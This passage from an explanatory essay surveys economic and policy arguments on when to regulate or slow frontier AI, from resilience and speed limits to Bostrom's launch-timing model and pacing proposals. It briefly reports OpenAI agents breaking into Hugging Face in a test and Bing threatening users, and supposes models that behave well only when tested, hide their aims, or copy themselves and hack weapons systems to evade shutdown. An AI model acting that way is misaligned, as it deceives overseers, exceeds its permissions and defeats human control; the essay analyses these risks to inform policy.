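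Narayanan and Kapoor, the computer scientists who reject probability estimates of extinction as a basis for policy, also propose an alternative to restriction in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They treat AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity or the internet. They expect its effects on the economy and society to take decades, because businesses have to turn new methods into products and people have to change how they work. They also expect people and organisations to stay in control, with more and more jobs consisting of supervising AI. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

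For catastrophic risks, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, which means strengthening whatever an attacker would have to get past or damage. Against biological weapons, this could include screening orders for synthetic DNA, watching for outbreaks and being able to make vaccines quickly. Such defences work against attackers who use no AI, or who use a model that no regulator controls. Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that if superintelligence never arrives, drastic measures against it would make ordinary problems such as inequality worse. A review on the law site Jotwell notes that they object only to what they see as overly aggressive safety laws. Their argument is compatible with laws on deepfakes, misinformation or lost jobs.

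Kapoor and Narayanan returned to the subject in May 2026 with *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, after the journalist Derek Thompson had accepted their economic argument but not their view of the risks. They concede that slow adoption doesn't protect against misuse, since attackers don't have to wait for businesses to reorganise. Safety then depends on whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more, and on how well society has prepared.

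The essay calls a government measure extraordinary if it acts on anticipated harms, restricts people who are not directly responsible for them, or bypasses normal lawmaking, for example through an emergency order. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger the justification it needs. A ban on releasing a model that has harmed nobody has at least the first feature. If the fear is misuse, it also has the second, because it restricts the developer and honest users.

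Kapoor and Narayanan also doubt that such a ban would last. Efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force, and they worked at all only because the weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. In their view, AI requires no equivalent material, and rival states can match the leading models within months. They accept that governments have neglected resilience, and they expect policymakers to end up with harsher and less effective controls if that continues.

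This case depends on having enough time. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that advanced AI will spread slowly, that its progress has strict speed limits, and that people can control it safely without alignment. Resilience also requires organisations across society, including hospitals, water companies and small firms, to improve their security, while an attacker needs to find only one that has not. OpenAI's GPT-6 models succeeded against AISI's hardest simulated network, which had no active defenders. This suggests that defenders would benefit from seeing a model's abilities before everyone else does, though it does not show that defence is hopeless. That benefit is why Kapoor and Narayanan are fairly comfortable with testing before release.

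### When misuse is itself the existential risk

The physicist Michael Nielsen argues that the danger lies in the power superhuman AI would confer, whether people or machines wielded it. In his view, the division between present misuse and future extinction mistakenly assumes that extinction would come from AI that escapes control. Many people dismiss existential risk altogether because they find a rogue AI implausible, but they may still have to worry about what a small group could do with superhuman AI.

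Nielsen builds on Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, the idea that a cheap, easily made technology could end civilisation. Nielsen calls such a technology a "recipe for ruin" and asks whether one exists that could kill everyone, or more than 90% of people. Nobody knows of one today. If one is possible, an AI that greatly speeds up science might find it within years instead of centuries, and would reduce the skill needed to use it.

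Some people would want to use AI to cause a catastrophe. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, moved from predicting the apocalypse to trying to cause it. Its attacks with sarin and other weapons killed dozens of people and affected thousands. Its weapons had limited success, and Nielsen fears that AI would give the next such group the competence Aum lacked. In the marginal-risk formula, a small rise in q₁ would then matter enormously because H would be so large.

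Nielsen thinks the reply that people could look up the same information made sense for early AI systems. But combining scattered knowledge into something usable is much of what an outstanding scientist does, and models are getting better at it. A model's refusals offer limited protection once others have its weights. Nielsen cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of further training made an open model far more helpful with pandemic agents. That experiment, too, measured what the model would provide, not what a person could then do with it.

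Nielsen thinks the best objection is that societies usually deal with dangerous technologies as problems arise, and would do so again by screening, policing and using AI for defence. Nielsen expects this to work well for a while, but to fail if abilities arrive faster than institutions can adapt, or if some weapon is much easier to make than to defend against. Nielsen admits that the argument relies on simplified models and that reasonable people differ over how much such reasoning should convince them.

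Nielsen concludes that if the danger lies in AI's power itself, research that makes AI obedient also brings the dangerous abilities closer, because obedient AI is easier to sell, a conclusion that is uncomfortable for many who worry about extinction. A reader of Nielsen's essay replied that developers could align a model to a principle such as refusing to develop technologies that human institutions cannot keep up with. This would help only if everyone with a comparable model did the same.

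One advantage of basing law on misuse is that researchers can measure some of the risk in advance. A treacherous turn might give no warning, but uplift trials could show models becoming steadily more useful to attackers before any attack succeeded. A government that responded only to evidence of misuse could therefore restrict a new model that had not yet harmed anyone.

### Where the two camps conflict

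Much of what each camp wants would also help the other. Weapons tests and incident reports serve both, and screening DNA orders would obstruct either a cult or an AI system trying to make a biological weapon. Kapoor and Narayanan rate voluntary pre-release tests low on their scale of how extraordinary a measure is, and Richards and colleagues agree that autonomous AI should have no part in decisions to launch nuclear weapons.

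Different concerns about AI lead to conflicting policies on open weights. Richards and colleagues think limits on open release make sense if the aim is to stop an AI from spreading beyond human control, but the same limits may make AI less transparent and help a few companies become monopolies. People who worry mainly about corporate power would consider that a present harm. Nielsen and Esvelt think safeguards permanently stop working once a model's weights are released. A marginal-risk rule would allow the release of weights that only match what is already public, and require much closer scrutiny of models that are far more capable. Governments have already faced such decisions, with mixed results.

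They also disagree about a model that is stronger than its predecessors but has no record of harm. Suppose a trial finds that the model makes success at some dangerous task 1.4 times as likely, with the same wide range of uncertainty as in the Active Site study. Someone who requires proof of marginal risk would allow its release, because the trial is consistent with no effect. Someone who fears a recipe for ruin would hold it back until a larger trial gave a clearer result, which would come too late if the developer had already published the weights.

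## Acting before there is proof

The argument's fourth premise is that waiting for proof of danger risks being too late. It rests on the evidence dilemma, the risk of acting either too early or too late. Bengio and colleagues write that this dilemma arises because AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess, but they recommend no particular policy. Some developers have already had to act without proof. In 2025, several companies released new models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

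David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described an older form of the problem in 1980. While a technology is new, people can still control it, but they know too little about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are clear, "control has become costly and slow", because too many people and businesses depend on the technology. Collingridge also proposed remedies, which Genus and Stirling think later writers have neglected (*Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). He wanted people to prefer decisions they could correct, keep several technical options open, choose designs that tolerate mistakes, and favour many small units over a few very large ones that need specialised and expensive infrastructure. A developer that releases a model in stages follows this advice because it can withdraw the model at any stage, which it cannot do once it has published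 the weights.

Governments have managed several kinds of technological danger well despite the dilemma, according to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law-review article on the decades since Collingridge wrote. Laws on car pollution came late but caught up with the problem because scientists understood the pollutants. Nuclear power and civil aviation can fail suddenly and disastrously, but competent organisations run them, engineers have built in several layers of protection, and almost everyone accepts the need for strict control. Governments have had more trouble with newly discovered ways of causing harm, with risks that depend on how people respond to a technology, and with broad, loosely defined capabilities.

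Frontier AI has features of both groups. Only a few companies can afford to train the strongest models, so regulators have few sites to watch, as with nuclear power. But the models' capabilities are extremely broad, and loss of control would be a new way of causing harm. According to the article, catching up late counts as a success only if the damage is neither sudden nor irreversible, a condition that matters a great deal for existential risk.

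### What waiting is worth

Option value, the benefit of keeping a choice open, can be used to calculate whether a delay is worthwhile. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and independently Claude Henry, worked out the idea in 1974 for projects that would permanently destroy a natural area.

Suppose a new AI model would bring a benefit of 10 in each of two periods, but releasing it has a 5% chance of causing an irreversible harm of 1,000. Releasing it now brings 20 in benefits and an average harm of 50, so it is worth −30. Waiting for one period gives up a benefit of 10. If waiting reveals whether the model is safe, the developer releases it only if it is, and waiting is worth 95% of 10, or 9.5. The table also includes cases where the harm is smaller and where waiting reveals nothing.

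| Possible harm | Release now | Wait and learn the truth | Wait and learn nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −30 | 9.5 | 0 |
| 100 | 15 | 9.5 | 5 |

With a harm of 100, releasing now is better than waiting, even if the wait would settle the matter. Waiting becomes better only when the harm exceeds 210. The possibility of irreversible harm therefore justifies delay only if the harm is large compared with the benefits people give up while they wait.

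If the developer learns nothing by waiting, waiting has no advantage. With a harm of 100, the developer loses a period of benefits and then faces the same decision. With a harm of 1,000, never releasing the model is worth 0 and is the best choice after the wait, but the developer could have made that choice at the start. The larger harm may therefore justify a ban, but not a delay.

The value of a delay depends heavily on how good the tests are, and most real tests are informative but imperfect. Suppose releasing a model brings a benefit of 10 but could cause a harm of 1,000. A test takes one period, never fails a safe model, and catches 90% of dangerous ones. Waiting for the result is then worth about 4.6. If the test catches only 80%, a model that passes still has about a 1% chance of causing the harm. That is slightly too high to justify release, so waiting for the test is worth nothing.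 If a dangerous model could recognise a test and behave well during it, the test would catch a smaller share of dangerous models.

### When only use reveals the harm

People have learned much of what they know about AI by building and using it. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, the economist Joshua Gans (2024) assumes that people can discover a harm from AI only where they have adopted it, and that wider adoption makes discovery more likely.

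As an example with invented numbers, suppose that adopting AI throughout the economy brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods and that, if AI is harmful, it also does damage of 5 in each. If society learns nothing after the first period, adoption is worthwhile only if the chance that AI is harmful is below 20%. Now suppose that full adoption reveals after one period whether AI is harmful, and that society can then abandon it if it is. Full adoption is then worthwhile if the chance of harm is below 33%, because the first period also serves as an experiment.

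The experiment is much riskier if society cannot abandon AI once it has adopted it. In the same example, full adoption at the start is best only if the chance of harm is below about 11%. If that chance is 20%, the best first step is to adopt AI in half of the economy, which gives a 50% chance of discovering a harm while the other half can still stay out.

Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* summarises Gans's view that a pause is worth having if people use it to learn about the harms, but that if they can't, they should continue developing AI unless they are very worried. Gans mainly has in mind harms such as lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks, which a society can suffer, notice and correct, whereas nobody could learn from human extinction afterwards.

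For existential risk, then, learning by using depends on whether weaker models reveal the dangers of stronger ones. Some lessons require running a model but not releasing it to the public. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, most of them ran on an unreleased model. Learning from this incident required training a capable model and running it in large numbers. A rule that delays release would still allow such lessons, whereas a ban on training would prevent them. However, delaying release would postpone the discovery of faults that only public use exposes.

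### Gradual adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, make the opposite assumption to Gans, that society learns about the danger simply as time passes. They imagine an economy in which each sector can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one but may turn out to have disastrous uses. If the disaster happens, some of the sectors that have switched cannot switch back. As long as it has not happened, the probability μ that it ever will falls according to

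dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ)

where λ is the yearly rate at which the disaster would strike if it were coming at all. In their worked example, μ starts at 20% and λ is 0.05, so a disaster would take 20 years on average to arrive. If nothing has gone wrong, μ falls to about 8% after 20 years and about 3% after 40.

The best policy is to adopt the technology gradually. Sectors where a disaster would do the least damage should switch first, and adoption should usually speed up as confidence grows. In one example, the damage would be between one and five times a sector's output, and half of the sectors that had switched could not switch back. If the new technology improves by 2.6% a year and the old one by 2%, full adoption should take about 40 years. If the new technology improves by 3.8% a year instead, full adoption should take almost 60 years.

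Acemoglu and Lensman argue that a technology that improves faster should be adopted more slowly, for two reasons. They assume that the damage grows with the technology's power, so one that improves faster can also do more harm. Faster growth also puts more of the benefits in the distant future, so a short delay gives up a smaller share of them. But if a disaster would do less damage than the technology's output is worth, faster improvement justifies faster adoption.

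Unregulated companies would adopt the technology too quickly because they would bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a government could improve the outcome by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk had fallen far enough. This result supports limits on particular uses more directly than limits on training.

The 40-year figure depends on the chosen numbers, especially the assumption that a disaster would take 20 years on average to arrive. If the average were two years, an uneventful period would build the same confidence ten times as fast. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that early adoption might teach people about the danger or increase it, but they leave both possibilities out. They also count every quiet year as evidence of safety, which would be a mistake with an AI system that was hiding its aims.

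### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

In *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), the economists Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo examine what can go wrong when a developer's confidence grows only because no disaster has happened yet, which they call "weak optimism". At each step the developer is just confident enough to continue, although society, which would bear more of the harm, would prefer to stop. They show that if the regulator relies on a simple tax on research, the worst-case harm to society has no upper limit. A fixed cap on development prevents this, because the developer has to stop at the cap however confident it feels. If the regulator is learning too, it can move the cap.

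*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines learning by doing, which happens as developers scale up a technology, with learning by waiting, which happens as time passes at a given scale. Scaling up is risky because it cannot be undone, but waiting postpones the benefits. Sometimes people need both kinds of learning, for instance when a side effect appears only at a large scale and only after enough time.

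One proposal is an adaptive speed limit on development. At each date, the regulator works out how far it would advance the technology itself, given what it knows, and forbids developers to go further. It charges them nothing for development below the limit. The regulator raises the limit after good news about the technology and leaves it unchanged after bad news.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this policy is robust, meaning that no other policy guarantees society a better result across all the ways a developer might learn and a wide range of motives it might have. If the developer knows no more than the regulator, it either goes up to the limit, as the regulator would have, or stops earlier. If it knows more, it may have found a reason to stop short. Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that the developer is more willing to gamble than society because it gains more from success or suffers less from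 failure. Anything that makes such a developer hesitate should worry society even more, so society does not lose when the developer goes slower than the limit.

The speed limit is also the only robust policy that the regulator would never want to abandon later. This matters because a developer that expects the regulator to give in has a reason to push ahead until it does. The results still hold if researchers can also use the extra time to make the technology safer.

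Koh and Sanguanmoo's proof does not show how low the limit should be. A regulator that badly underestimated the danger would set it too high, and the guarantee would be worth little. They also do not say who should set the limit or how to monitor and enforce it. Their analysis models one developer and one regulator, so it does not cover a rival abroad that ignores the rule.

They say the 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause seems premature in hindsight, because people have learned a great deal from stronger systems, which have not caused significant harm. Their paper is dated 2 June 2026, shortly before the attack on Hugging Face, though the attack did too little damage to refute them. But a good outcome doesn't prove that the risk was worth taking, since a gamble with a 5% chance of disaster ends well 19 times out of 20.

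### How long a law takes

An adaptive speed limit assumes that the regulator can respond as soon as it learns something, but legislatures are much slower. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that Congress can take several years to act, and that AI could go in that time from "an amusing toy" to the equivalent of a country full of geniuses.

A law may take 18 months to come into force. In that time, a measure of ability that doubles every four months, which is close to METR's recent estimates for its time horizon, grows about 23-fold. Even at METR's slowest estimate, it grows about 7-fold. At the faster rate, a government that wants a rule in force by the time models can do 1,000-hour tasks would have to start work when they can do tasks of about 44 hours, which is roughly the level METR reported in November 2026.

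This is the best argument for the fourth premise, because a legislature could respond too slowly even to a danger that grew steadily in full view. But a model with a horizon 23 times longer is not 23 times more dangerous, and the growth may slow. A government can also act faster than usual in an emergency.

Legislators who start 18 months ahead have to write rules for models they have never seen. Amodei says that Anthropic has had this difficulty several times with its own voluntary safety rules. A company that sets rigid requirements for future models may well spend 95% of its compliance effort on ones that hardly matter, and then discover that it left out some of the biggest risks. A company can rewrite its own rules much more easily than a legislature can. Legislators could pass the legal powers early and let a regulator choose and revise the tests. The slow work of legislating would then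 be finished before the powers were needed, although legislators would have to trust the regulator with more discretion.

### Later chances to intervene

Many of those who would regulate present harms first rely on later chances to stop a dangerous AI. Swoboda and colleagues call this the checkpoints argument and reconstruct it with five checkpoints:

- People decide whether to build a superintelligence at all.
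- They decide whether to give up control of the resources it needs.
- They decide whether to automate the whole economy.
- They decide whether to give it access to weapons of mass destruction.
- They can shut it down if it becomes a threat.

The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about an all-powerful doomsday computer is "don't build one". In 2016, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, asked whether people wouldn't notice what was happening and turn the computers off. He has since said that AI could pose an existential risk, mainly because of malicious use.

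Several checkpoints help most if they fail for different reasons. Five independent checkpoints, each with an even chance of working, would all fail only about 3% of the time. But one cause could make several fail at once. For example, if people did not realise that a system was dangerous, they would have no reason to withhold resources from it or to shut it down.

Swoboda and colleagues also doubt that the checkpoints after the creation of a superintelligence, including access to weapons and the off switch, would stop it. A superintelligence would not need people to give it access to weapons, because it could break into the systems that control them. It could also copy itself to many places and make itself so important to power grids and banks that shutting it down would do great damage. These arguments follow fairly easily from the definition of a superintelligence, but they are weaker for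 the less capable systems that would probably come first. For example, Hugging Face shut out OpenAI's agents, though OpenAI's late alert shows how easily people can reach a checkpoint without noticing.

Swoboda and colleagues see more promise in stopping at the point of deciding whether to build a superintelligence, but this would work only if people recognised in time what they were about to build and agreed not to build it. Recognising it is difficult because new abilities can appear unexpectedly and the tools researchers use to examine a model's internal workings sometimes produce plausible but wrong explanations. Agreeing to stop may also be difficult. No leading AI company joined the pause proposed in 2023, and Swoboda and colleagues doubt that companies would be more willing to stop when profits were larger.

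The checkpoints argument is therefore a poor reason to do nothing. Its most reliable checkpoint is a decision not to build something, and if companies would not make that decision voluntarily, a government would have to impose it. The government would need a law, a way to recognise the dangerous model and probably an agreement with other countries. It could not arrange all of these in the week somebody was ready to start training.

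### Waiting for evidence or going to get it

A government that is not ready to restrict AI can still try to learn more about its risks. Nearly everyone in the debate supports this, but they disagree about what else to do while the evidence is limited. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a 2024 article by 17 researchers, argues that the risks should "meet a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt "highly committal policy". Supporters of this approach also want governments to encourage testing before release, require companies to disclose more, and protect independent researchers from legal threats.

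Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that too high a standard of evidence can make the missing evidence harder to get. Companies hold much of it and choose what to publish. After users found in 2023 that Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes threatened them, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. Researchers also tend to study whatever is easy to measure, and technology companies employ or fund many of them. Some systems work well for a long time before they fail. The space shuttle Challenger flew successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986, and that record helped persuade engineers to neglect safety warnings.

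Casper and colleagues add that industries have often asked for more evidence to delay regulation. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who had helped the company play down the dangers of smoking, later wrote that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay". The comparison is only partly fair. Tobacco companies disputed evidence about people who were already ill, whereas nobody has comparable evidence about extinction by AI, so someone can ask for more evidence in good faith. But the tobacco case is a good reason to be suspicious when a company asks for evidence that only it could provide.

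The practical proposal in Casper and colleagues' paper relies on a distinction between substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, and process regulation, which governs how they go about it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring packets to list their ingredients is process regulation. Casper and colleagues accept that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to introduce process rules sooner, because these rules are how a government gains better understanding.

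"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" lists 15 measures that would produce evidence without assuming that any particular risk is real. Developers would have to register their strongest models, report on the risks, and document their security, their use of computing power and their procedures for shutting a model down. Other measures would require independent risk assessments, reports of serious incidents and protection for whistleblowers. By the paper's count, in February 2025 the European Union had fully adopted nine of the 15 and the United States only one, a government institute for AI. California has since made some of the others compulsory in the state through SB 53.

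The two sides are closer than their papers' titles suggest. Both want more testing and disclosure, and both accept that strict limits need better evidence than reporting duties do. Casper and colleagues' argument therefore strongly supports acting early, but mostly through measures that do not restrict a model. They also tend to treat the burden of these measures as negligible. That is plausible for registering a model but less so for an independent assessment, which takes time and requires the developer to give outsiders access.

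Process rules can produce evidence that models are getting better at hacking or that incidents are becoming more common, but they cannot show how a system would behave once it could overpower people, because nobody can safely test that. If a government required conclusive evidence of that behavior before restricting any model, it would in practice never restrict one.

### When disclosure was no longer enough

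In the June essay, Amodei tries to say when a government should move from gathering evidence to restricting models. Amodei writes that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic already believed AI might one day help make biological weapons or even threaten humanity through its own misbehaviour. But nobody knew what form the risks would take or how best to test for them, so a detailed law would probably have imposed pointless duties and missed the real dangers. Anthropic therefore supported laws requiring companies to disclose their safety procedures, test results and serious incidents. Legislators could later use what they learned to write more precise rules.

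By June 2026 he thought that time had come. His main evidence was Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's own model, which had shown that frontier models pose serious risks to cybersecurity. He proposed rules like those for aircraft. A qualified outside body would test every model above a threshold of training compute for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. The law would limit this power to the four risks and protect against political favouritism.

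The evidence for the four risks is uneven. Amodei treats the danger from cyberattacks as established, but he writes only that biological risks may soon follow and that serious risks from autonomous AI "may not be far behind". His proposal therefore still rests on a forecast for loss of control, which may be enough to justify a measure as mild as compulsory testing. Anthropic has a commercial interest in tests that smaller rivals could not easily afford.

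In June, Amodei proposed nothing stricter. He thought that the most powerful systems might soon resemble nuclear material more than aircraft, and that governments might then need harsher measures, but he did not want to propose them before the evidence supported them. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face the next month. By September, he was saying that the whole industry should slow down.

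## Choosing when to slow development

In the September 2026 essay that called for a slowdown, Amodei also wrote that pausing AI "made little sense" in 2023, because developers would not have known what to do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents, and they could not deceive, manipulate or hack to any significant degree, so researchers had little opportunity to study those dangers. He calls current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and how it can go wrong. He believes companies could greatly reduce the risk if they had an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of ability and used it for alignment research.

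Amodei wants companies to keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, with outside evaluators checking that they have. Anthropic has committed to giving such evaluators much the same access as its employees have. Amodei also wants companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and a limit on the rate of progress, and governments to seek an agreement with authoritarian states.

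A delay could also help people outside the AI companies. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to "harden" against new capabilities, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The best time for a delay depends partly on its purpose. A water company can improve its security at any time, but a researcher studying how models deceive people needs a model capable of deception.

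### Launching superintelligence now or never

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) tries to calculate the best time to launch a superintelligence. He compares the launch to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that did what people wanted might cure most of what kills them. The calculation counts only the interests of people alive today.

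The simplest version offers a choice between launching at once and never launching. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, Bostrom assumes, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone immediately, it raises life expectancy as long as

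(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever x is below about 97%.

That limit depends heavily on how much life a successful launch would add. If it added only 20 years, for a total of 60, the limit would be 33%. Many people would refuse a coin toss that would either double their remaining life or end it, even though their remaining life would stay the same on average. Bostrom allows for this in later versions by giving less weight to each additional year, which makes the best delays somewhat longer.

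### How long to wait for a safer system

A society can also launch later, after safety research has lowered the risk, but people go on dying while it waits. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch, which is 1/40, and m₁ the rate after a successful one, which is 1/1,400. The probability that the launch ends in catastrophe starts at p₀ and falls at a steady rate r. In Bostrom's model, life expectancy is highest if the launch happens after t years, where

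t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

If the result is negative, the best time is now. When the risk is fairly low, the rule is roughly to wait as long as another year of research lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than 2.5 percentage points, because the average person has about a 2.5% chance of dying of something else that year.

The table shows the formula's results for several cases. A yearly reduction of 10% lowers a risk of 20% to 18% after one year.

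| Risk if launched now | Research cuts risk by 1% a year | By 10% a year | By 50% a year | By 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | launch now | launch now | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | launch now | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | launch now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

Long delays make sense only when the risk is high and research lowers it slowly but steadily. Fast research soon removes most of the risk. If research achieves almost nothing, so does waiting. In the model, launching is then the better choice even at a 50% risk of killing everyone, because another year's delay would lower that risk by only half a percentage point, while about one person in 40 would die in that time.

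### Fast until the system exists, then a short pause

Safety research probably won't progress at a steady rate. Before a dangerous system exists, researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Once they have the system, they can run it under controlled conditions, look for its faults and use its abilities to speed up their own work. Bostrom therefore assumes that progress will then be very rapid for weeks or months, fast for about a year, close to its old rate for several years, and very slow after that.

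Under these assumptions, a month of delay adds the most safety just after developers have built the system and before they deploy it widely. The best pause at that point usually lasts from a few months to a few years. In many of Bostrom's scenarios, it would even be best to speed up development before that point, so that the fast research could begin earlier.

A further version adds safety tests, because nobody will know exactly how dangerous the system is. When the system becomes available, its risk could be any of seven equally likely values from 1% to 99%, with an average of 50%. Developers run a test each time their research has cut the risk by another fifth, and the probability of failing a test equals the system's risk at that moment. The average risk has fallen to 40% by the first test. A pass lowers the estimate to about 24%, and a fail raises it to about 64%. The best plan is then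 to launch early if the system keeps passing and late if it keeps failing, instead of setting a fixed date in advance.

A system capable of a treacherous turn might pass every one of these tests, and each pass would bring the launch closer.

### What the result depends on

Bostrom's advice depends mostly on assuming that success nearly abolishes ageing and that only existing people count. In the table's case where the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best delay is eight months. If a successful launch raised life expectancy to only 60 years instead of 1,400, the best delay would be almost 11 years.

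Counting future generations changes the answer even more. Suppose the goal is humanity's survival, other dangers have a 0.1% chance of ending it each year, and a successful launch would remove those dangers. The same formula then gives a delay of 29 years, because each year of waiting carries a 0.1% risk to humanity instead of a 2.5% risk to each person. Bostrom similarly showed in 2003 that very long delays could be worthwhile if they lowered existential risk.

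Better medicine would also make waiting less harmful. If people were confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years without superintelligence, Bostrom thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years, since most people now alive could still expect to see the launch. The best launch date also varies among people alive today. As in Jones's model, poorer people should accept more risk, which means preferring an earlier launch. Bostrom adds that the old and the ill should also prefer one, because they have less time to wait.

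In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström finds Bostrom's paper reckless. He accepts that Bostrom openly limits the analysis to existing people, but thinks this lets Bostrom disown the advice as a mere calculation, and he holds Bostrom responsible for publishing this analysis before one that includes future generations. Häggström also objects that the model measures wellbeing and mostly leaves out what people want. He expects that most people would find it mad to be asked what chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept in return for living to 1,000. Häggström demands the collective consent of a solid majority of the world's population, which Bostrom does not mention.

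Governments act mainly for people who are already alive, so a calculation limited to them is useful. But many living people want humanity to outlast them, and a model that leaves this out doesn't fully represent even their interests. Häggström's criticism of this omission is well founded. It is weaker against the idea of a late pause, which does not depend on Bostrom's view of whose lives count. Someone who gave great weight to future generations would want a much longer delay, but could also want most of it to come when research was most productive.

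Bostrom says that his models do not by themselves support any particular policy, and he lists many ways a pause could backfire. Three concern timing. If a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse a later one. If chips and methods keep improving during a pause, progress may be dangerously fast once the pause ends. A short pause may also turn into a permanent ban. Bostrom finds one kind of pause most attractive, where the leading developer uses up its lead on extra precautions, because it ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he puts current leads at a few months, so this kind of pause might be much shorter than the ones his models favour.

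### Four ways to slow down

In August 2026, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* offered four options for the US government:

- Companies stop improving their strongest models and use all their computing power to serve customers.
- They devote at least 70% of their computing power to customers and 25% to safety research that they publish.
- They use only AI models that are at least nine months old to help with AI research.
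- Outside assessors estimate the existential risk from each company, and the government caps it, for example at 1% a month.

The proposal describes a full stop as a stopgap until one of the other measures is ready. It describes the risk cap as probably the best system and the hardest to run well. Under such a cap, a company could go faster when it had good evidence of safety, and would have a reason to choose safer methods even if they were less efficient. A fixed division of computing power would mostly slow development while models were still fairly weak, but the AI Futures Project thinks extra time is most valuable later, when progress is most dangerous and AI can help with safety research.

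A risk cap of 1% a month is extremely high by the standards of other industries. US aviation rules, for example, allow at most one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours. The AI Futures Project admits that the cap is high, but doubts that companies could keep the risk down to even 1% during very rapid progress.

The group is confident that aggressive pacing should begin by the time companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than give up AI. It calls this the Automated Coder milestone, and its members' median forecasts range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether aggressive pacing would already be worthwhile, but all of them want the government to start a moderate version now for practice. They estimate that China would take about a year to catch up if American progress stopped, so the United States could slow down alone for about that long. An international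 agreement could allow a much longer slowdown. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the group had called in July for delaying superintelligence until 2040.

### A limit on danger and a limit on delay

These proposals contain two promises, that the danger will stay below some level and that a rival will not have time to take the lead. The economist Li Gan examines whether a government can keep both. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, defines the hazard as the monthly rate at which humanity would irreversibly lose control of AI, and writes it as

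hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S)

Here F is the ability of the strongest model and S is the amount of safety knowledge. The term h(F) is the danger from operating a model of that ability, and k(F) is the danger from each step to a stronger one. Slowing down spreads the same steps over more months, so the total danger from the steps stays the same, but people are exposed to each model for longer. If safety research produces nothing, a steady slowdown therefore increases the total risk. In this framework, delay helps mainly by giving researchers time to increase S.

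Gan's scenario begins at the Automated Coder and ends with AI that outperforms the best experts at almost every mental task. At full speed, this progress takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. The government caps the combined monthly risk of catastrophe from three companies at about 5%. No level of ability may arrive more than 12 months late, because a longer delay might let a rival overtake.

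Without any new safety knowledge, the hazard from operating the final model would be about 57 times the cap, so research would have to halve it about 5.8 times. Even if companies spent all their computing power on safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, for a total of about 17 months. That fits within the 30 months they have, though they also need time and computing power to develop the models. If safety research were half as productive as Gan assumes, it would need more than 34 months, and no policy could keep both promises.

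One policy that can work is for companies to devote all their computing power to safety for a year, without improving their models' abilities, and then follow the full-speed path one year late. In the scenario, computing power quadruples during that year, so research on abilities that would have taken half of the companies' computing power now takes an eighth, and the rest can go to safety.

This policy leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed, even if safety research is only 69% as productive as Gan assumes. At the assumed productivity, the risk is 2%. Customers would lose 13% of the value they would have got from AI services over five years. The policy would be harder to carry out than that figure suggests, because customers would get nothing for the first 30 months. The five-year loss is small only because later services are worth so much more, and a company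 with no revenue for that long might not survive to provide them. If the government could be sure that research was as productive as Gan assumes, it could choose a version with seven and a half months of learning, which would reduce the five-year loss to 4.1% but leave an 8% risk.

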